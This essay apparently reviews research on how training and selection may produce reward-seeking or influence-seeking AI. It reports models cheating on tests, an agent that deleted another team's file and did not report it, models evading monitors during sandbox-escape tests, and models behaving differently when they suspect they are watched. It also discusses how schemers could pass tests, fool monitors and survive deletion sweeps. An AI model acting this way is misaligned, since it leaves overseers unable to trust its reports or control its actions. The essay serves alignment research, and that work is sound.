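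The Assistant may not be a single coherent character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers could be a patchwork with values nobody intended. Such an assistant would be closer to a kludge of motives than to a schemer.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. The network may only simulate the Assistant, much as a computer runs a program, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. In the second case, training could favour influence-seeking in the network while the persona remained pleasant and sincere. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that longer and more intensive training after pretraining may make future models less like personas.

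### Whether the persona or the text replicates

According to *Persona Parasitology*, the replicator behind the Spiral personas is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models. The persona is a symptom of that pattern, somewhat as a cough is of a virus. In Hull's terms, the text that users share would be the most visible replicator, and the persona would be an interactor.

A prompt might bring out a gentle persona that cares about its user, fears deletion, and asks the user to post the prompt so that others can meet it. Some readers might then try the prompt, and some of them might lose sleep, money or friends over the persona. The persona may have no wish to hurt anyone, and its sincerity may be why people share the prompt. *Persona Parasitology* suggests that selection could even favour personas that appear to suffer, or really do. If so, even real kindness in a persona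 wouldn't show that the prompt behind it is harmless.

The distinction is useful, but text may not have been the main replicator in this case. The seeds worked only some of the time when Lopez tried them, and new cases seem to have become rarer after GPT-4o. A short prompt may therefore have triggered something already in the weights. *Persona Parasitology* allows for this by comparing the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise spontaneously and then make other proteins misfold. When personas arise on their own, counting them overstates how far the text has spread.

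A researcher could test the claim by changing an arbitrary detail in a seed, such as replacing the spiral with a lighthouse, and checking whether lighthouses appear in later posts. If they did, the detail would be spreading from user to user through the text, whereas if spirals kept returning, they would be coming from the model's weights. The results could be hard to interpret, because users and models can combine pieces of several texts, leaving no clear line of descent.

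### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI as a whole. AI agents will differ, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. Since he thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential agents to be selfish. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it should usually perform better. Companies that want to beat their rivals will then copy it.

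In this argument, selection acts on agents and designs competing in a market. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome attracted users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome. Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product even though browsers have no desire to spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. Whether selection favors selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard today's systems as domesticated. They don't think domestication guarantees safety,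 since people have also bred vicious dogs and a military might want lethal AI.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "selfish". For Hendrycks, behaviour is selfish if it helps an agent's information to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Boudry and Friederich use the word for a system that unconditionally wants to go on existing. They note that describing a cocker spaniel's genes as using its floppy ears to manipulate people doesn't tell us whether the dog is selfish. An AI that customers love could likewise spread widely without caring whether it survives. Hendrycks's conclusion about losing control requires agents that act against people, not just information that spreads, and his argument that such agents will emerge depends on competition rewarding ruthlessness.

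Competition doesn't always do that. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, helped by regulation and by lawsuits such as those that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the Lockerbie bombing. But passengers notice crashes, whereas a customer may never learn that a coding agent special-cased a test, so the comparison is most reassuring for faults that buyers or regulators can see.

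Selection during training raises another difficulty for the domestication argument. Boudry's follow-up essay, *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is largely true of fixed weights, but during training, fooling a grader earns reward, which strengthens whatever pattern produced the answer. A company can therefore fully control which models it releases while its reward favours patterns inside them that it would never have chosen.

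Boudry replies to a similar objection that breeders have always worked with incomplete knowledge too, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour long before anyone understood genes. But a capable model, unlike a dog, might work out the selection criteria and behave well only until it has been selected. Boudry and Friederich object that such a model must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about the origin, but a motive that arose in some other way, for instance from a fictional character, could still survive selection because it was hidden.

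### How domestication could end

An AI system that copied itself without human approval would be feral, like an animal that escapes human control and chooses its own mates. For natural selection to take over, the copies would also have to vary in ways that later copies inherited, and they would have to succeed by getting computers and avoiding deletion rather than by pleasing people. This would have to continue for many generations. Boudry and Friederich add that escape alone might not be enough, because an intelligent AI could plan its own changes instead of leaving them to blind selection.

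Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. In an earlier paper, they argued that open models already have many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their different tastes may lead AI to develop in different directions.

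That answer works where tastes differ, but some selectors have similar tastes. Online platforms may all reward engagement, for example, and attackers will all prefer systems that get past filters. Selection by people can then produce harmful traits without any system going feral. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to human intentions. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but it does little to protect the victims.

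Once systems had escaped, attempts to remove them could select for copies that are harder to remove. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 escaped copies are good at evading detection, and that each sweep deletes 90% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the evasive ones. The evasive share rises to about 8% after the first sweep, 45% after the second and 88% after the third, even if no new copies appear. The three sweeps cut the total from 1,000 to about 8, but the remaining copies could multiply again.

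Boudry thinks such an escape is likely eventually, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still have many of the traits people bred into them, and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. Escaped AI systems might also keep for some time the dispositions they had at release, whether helpful or influence-seeking.

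## What prevents influence-seeking patterns and what removes them

Finding and deleting escaped AI systems eliminates the ones that are easiest to detect and leaves the rest. Developers can run into the same problem long before any system escapes, whenever they discard or retrain a model because it failed a test. Preventing an influence-seeking pattern from forming is safer because it doesn't rely on a test to detect the pattern.

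### Conditions that keep such patterns from arising

Planning for influence takes effort, so training favours it only if it earns back what it costs. Suppose the planning costs a coding agent c points of reward per task because it uses up steps. The agent can recover this only on tasks with flawed scoring. If f is the share of such tasks, s is the chance that the agent exploits a flaw successfully, and g is the extra reward for doing so, planning pays when

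f × s × g > c

Suppose 10% of tasks have flaws that an agent can exploit for 3 points each, and the agent loses 0.1 points per task by planning how to exploit them. An agent that succeeds half the time gains an average of 0.15 points per task, for a net gain of 0.05. A less capable agent that succeeds one time in five gains only 0.06, which is less than it loses by planning, so training favours an agent that just does the work. Christiano offered this reassurance about early models, but it stops applying as models become more capable.

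Rewards that match the developers' intentions should protect for longer. If the developers repair two-thirds of the flawed tasks, even an agent that exploits every remaining flaw gains no net advantage. The same repairs remove the advantage that reward-seekers and kludges have over the intended motive. Developers can't repair every flaw, so Redwood Research suggests scoring the most influential parts of training most carefully, especially near the end.

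Developers can also try to give a good motive an early advantage, for example by training the model on descriptions of its intended character before reinforcement learning begins. Redwood Research expects this to help less as developers use more reinforcement learning, because long training can gradually remove whatever earns low reward. OpenAI's experiment with 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs gives this concern some support, since the documents' effect had mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning. Developers probably also need accurate rewards to preserve the good motive.

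Influence-seeking has little advantage over reward-seeking if nothing carries over from one task to the next. Developers can give agents short assignments, start each one without notes from earlier ones, and keep a model from writing or rating its successor's training data. Redwood Research gives the example of asking many agents to improve small parts of the training process, each with a small budget, instead of telling one system to advance the frontier of AI. These limits make coordination worse, as in a human bureaucracy, and commercial pressure discourages them because companies want agents that can run long projects. They are also much less effective against a schemer, whose goal already extends beyond any single assignment.

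### Inoculation prompting

When developers can't fix the scoring, they can change the instructions to match it. If they tell an agent to repair a bug honestly, but it can pass a faulty test only by disobeying, training strengthens whatever led it to disobey. Inoculation prompting removes that pressure by instructing the agent to pass every test, so it can score as high as a reward-seeker by obeying. After training, the developers drop the instruction and hope the agent goes back to honest repairs.

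In the insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss, models did not become broadly malicious when their training prompts included a request for the insecure code, which supports the idea. But those models learned by imitating examples. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover cheats that nobody anticipated, and an instruction written beforehand may not cover them.

Developers can check the result by removing the instruction and measuring how often the model still cheats. Redwood Research counts any remaining cheating as evidence of misalignment, but thinks the method could be very valuable even if it works imperfectly. A model with some good motives might act on them once it believes training is over.

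One weakness of the method is that it depends on how the model behaves without an instruction that it saw throughout training. Mallen therefore suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the instruction, on tasks where the developers trust the scoring most. The method is also hard to apply to work for real customers, who don't ask for cheating. The developers would have to attach the instruction afterwards to attempts that the model made without it, which Mallen expects to be less effective.

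His most serious concern is that inoculation could replace reward-seeking with scheming. The instruction is meant to let the model earn reward in training without changing its values. A schemer also earns reward in training to keep its values from changing. A model that sees such instructions throughout training could learn to guard whatever goals it has, including bad ones. More generally, Redwood Research warns that methods for separating a model's skills from its motives might produce a model that can apply its skills to any goal.

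Anders Woodruff and Mallen have proposed a fallback for when training will produce some bad motive anyway. Developers would first teach the model mild reward-seeking, such as a desire for a high score on the current task. When the model cheats, training might then strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. In deployment, developers could grant the high score, which might leave the model free to concentrate on the work. Redwood Research acknowledges that this approach could make cheating more common during training, or make the model's reward-seeking more coherent.

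### Rewards for process

Outcome rewards give each step credit for what happens later. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens the action at step t in proportion to its return:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 point at the end for passing the tests. If a coding agent deletes a failing test at its second step and passes the others at its tenth, the deletion has a return of 1, the same as a real repair.

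A process reward scores the steps themselves. One version is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), in which an overseer adds a score to each action based on how good it seems in the long run. If the overseer gives −2 for deleting the test and +1 for repairing the code, the two returns become −1 and 2. Training now makes the deletion less likely, even though it led to a pass. Measured results may get worse, however, because the overseer can mark down an unusual step that would have worked.

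Process rewards weaken selection for motives that aim at the outcome. An agent that wants to pass tests by any available means loses its advantage when passing doesn't determine its reward. But Mallen argues in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that process rewards don't weaken selection for schemers. A schemer wants to be selected because that serves its later goal, so it does whatever leads to selection, whether that is passing tests or taking steps the overseer will approve. Reward-seekers adjust in the same way.

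A process reward can still make a schemer less harmful, because an overseer who understands each step can penalise the dangerous ones whatever the schemer's motive. Christiano's *What failure looks like* similarly suggests that avoiding end-to-end optimization, in which training scores only the final result of a long chain of work, might help prevent influence-seeking because people would better understand the reasoning that emerged. On this view, the protection disappears when the steps become too complicated for the overseer to follow.

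Some process rewards could even encourage long-term goals. A company that wants faster AI progress over several years can't wait that long to assign rewards, so it may reward work that looks like a contribution. Mallen points out that an AI might then adopt the progress itself as a goal. That goal would extend far beyond the AI's task, and the company would have selected it on purpose.

### What an immune system has to know

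If prevention fails, developers have to find the pattern and remove it. Christiano's "immune systems" can do this only if the suppressor has an epistemic advantage, meaning that it knows or understands something the influence-seeker doesn't. If the suppressor lacks that advantage, the influence-seeker might even take over the immune system and use it to gain more influence.

Developers can have this advantage without being more intelligent than the model, just as an examiner with an answer key can mark the work of a candidate who knows the subject better. They know which tests they have kept back, can run the same model thousands of times, and can inspect its internal activity. Boudry's dog breeders had less information about genes than developers have about weights, but their dogs weren't trying to work out the selection criteria. The developers' advantage shrinks when a capable model has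 more information about how they test it.

People also can't read everything that millions of agents do, so they have to automate much of the immune system. Christiano objects that an immune system built with machine learning faces the same pressure towards influence-seeking. If developers reward a monitor whenever they agree with its reports, training will favour one that looks vigilant to them, whether its goal is to catch misbehaviour or to remain in use.

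Developers can use one copy of a model to watch another, an arrangement called untrusted monitoring. This is more promising against reward-seekers than against influence-seekers. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking copy to report misbehaviour, because covering for the other copy would put its own reward at risk for no benefit. An influence-seeking copy might stay silent, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw the model that both copies run on. Even a reward-seeking monitor has no reason to report something that the developers wouldn't recognise as misbehaviour.

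Automated safety research has a similar weakness. A fitness-seeking AI tries to do well in ways that someone might check, and much safety research is hard to check. Redwood Research compares the likely result to a Potemkin village, because the research would look impressive but have little substance.

Automated research should work better on failures that researchers can measure, such as how often a model gives deceptive answers. But even from a large improvement, researchers couldn't tell whether the treated model had become more honest or had learned which answers the measure counts as deceptive. They also couldn't tell whether the AIs doing the research wanted safer models or just better scores, because either aim could have led to the same methods. Influence-seeking is even harder to target because nobody yet has a reliable measure of it.

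### The developers' bind

Testing a model before release adds another round of selection, which favours models with bad motives that pass the tests as much as models with good motives.

Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 50 have the intended motive, 40 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. In a test, 90% of the models with the intended motive pass, but only 10% of the reward-seekers do, because they cheat where the developers can see it. The influence-seekers behave well in order to be released, so 90% of them pass too. The developers can discard the models that fail or retrain them until they pass. The table assumes that retraining gives half of the failed reward-seekers the intended motive, turns the other half into influence-seekers, and doesn't change the motives of the other models.

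| | Intended motive | Reward-seekers | Influence-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| After discarding failures | 45 | 4 | 9 |
| After retraining failures | 68 | 4 | 28 |

Discarding works well against the reward-seekers and raises the share of models with the intended motive from 50% to 78%. But there are still five well-motivated models for every influence-seeker, as there were at the start. More tests of the same kind would never change that ratio, because both groups pass equally often. Only a test that influence-seekers fail more often than well-motivated models can improve it.

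Retraining leaves more usable models and nearly triples the number of influence-seekers. To keep the ratio at five to one, at least 30 of the 36 failed reward-seekers would have to come out of retraining with the intended motive. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably depends on how the developers retrain. Penalising the exact behaviour they caught seems riskier than repairing the rewards that led to it.

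Mallen's behavioral selection model describes the same situation as two conflicting requirements for the misaligned model. It has to cheat to score well in training, but it can't appear to cheat if it is to pass inspection. A plain reward-seeker fails one requirement or the other. A model can satisfy both if it has the intended motive and the rewards are accurate enough, or if its motives aim at deployment itself.

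In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen sees three choices for a developer whose careful tests keep detecting misalignment in the models it trains: release a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors. A company in a race may choose to train against the warning signs, even though this risks producing a model whose misalignment it can't detect. He thinks it wouldn't be exceptionally difficult to avoid fitting a model too closely to the tests if there were no race.

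One large benefit of early detection is that it gives developers evidence to show managers and regulators, because most reward-seekers misbehave openly at first. Redwood Research thinks this evidence could justify a pause, or a larger budget for slower and safer methods, and so break the cycle of detecting bad behaviour and using training that only hides it.

### Held-out tests, internal readings and clean memories

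A held-out test, which developers never use to train the model, can reveal cheating that the training rewards missed. Honest tests are held-out tests designed to tell reward-seekers from influence-seekers. A held-out test gradually loses its value if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, even if no test question enters the training data. If a bad training method has a 10% chance of producing a model that passes by luck, and developers try 20 such methods, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Mallen therefore wants developers to find out why a change improved the test result before they rely on it.

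Reading a model's internal computations could reveal things that behavioural tests miss, because a model chooses its answers but probably can't deliberately control how its thoughts appear in its low-level activity. Anthropic's monitor, for example, found signs of grader awareness in training episodes where the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. Ideally, the computation behind the reading would be too simple for the model to manipulate intelligently.

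Current methods fall well short of that ideal. Researchers can recognise some concepts in a network, such as a grader, but an influence-seeking motive might not correspond to any single thing they know how to look for. Training against the readings can also make them uninformative without any intention on the model's part, just as a network can fit the quirks of its training data. The readings are most reliable when developers only observe them, but developers lose some of the benefit by not training on them.

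Clearing memory is the simplest remedy, and it can work without anyone understanding the pattern. If the pattern exists only in notes or messages, deleting them removes it. Regular resets also prevent advantages from building up over time, but they don't remove a pattern in the weights, because they don't change what the model is disposed to do when it starts again.

In experiments where Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A reviewer should therefore delete a rejected cheat from the shared record and restart any agent that has already read it. Agents stuck on the same problem may still produce the text again, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt the message board that the company had cleared.

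Some of the deleted notes would have been useful, so a company may prefer to keep and inspect them. Redwood Research recommends limiting communication that people can't read, using monitors that keep no memory between checks, and auditing models throughout deployment. The audits are meant to catch motives that spread through shared notes only after release.

### Low cheating rates and weaker monitoring

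Some current models rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tested 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and recorded how often each one cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example of cheating, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

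Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the low rates more convincing. The results suggest that modern training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, but they are weaker evidence about motives. GPT-6.2 Astra may want to do what users ask, or it may lack the habits that lead other models to cheat. An influence-seeker that expected scrutiny would also keep its rate low. The high rates are easier to interpret, because a competent influence-seeker would probably avoid such conspicuous behaviour. They suggest reward-seeking or a kludge of bad habits.

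Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. There is some support for this in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report which says Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. But good behaviour on small tasks doesn't show that a model is safe in higher-stakes settings, because it may have good motives or may be waiting for a larger opportunity.

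Low rates on ordinary tasks also don't carry over to every setting. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tested five leading models on hacking challenges. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI used another model to find the cheats and treats its counts as lower limits, since that model may have missed some. The tested models may not have regarded the shortcuts as wrong, or they may have been defending themselves, and neither explanation requires a desire for influence.

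A low rate of misbehaviour is also hard to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI research, reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, but its score alone won't show whether the suspicion had an effect.

Imagine a model that takes off-limits files in 1% of cases where it suspects a test and in 40% of the others. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, its overall rate is

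0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%

A model that takes the files in 3% of cases whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score and be far safer to release. Researchers could try to tell the two models apart by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with the grader in Claude Fable 5, and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

Developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so they also need to monitor what the agents do (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). But the epistemic advantage this requires seems to be shrinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues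 (2026) find that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

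In another AISI test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because the researchers had asked for the escapes, the results measure ability, not motive. Mythos 5.2 even refused to try in 64% of all its runs, although the researchers had turned off its safeguards. But an influence-seeking pattern in a model with this ability would be harder to catch than the same pattern in an older one. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.
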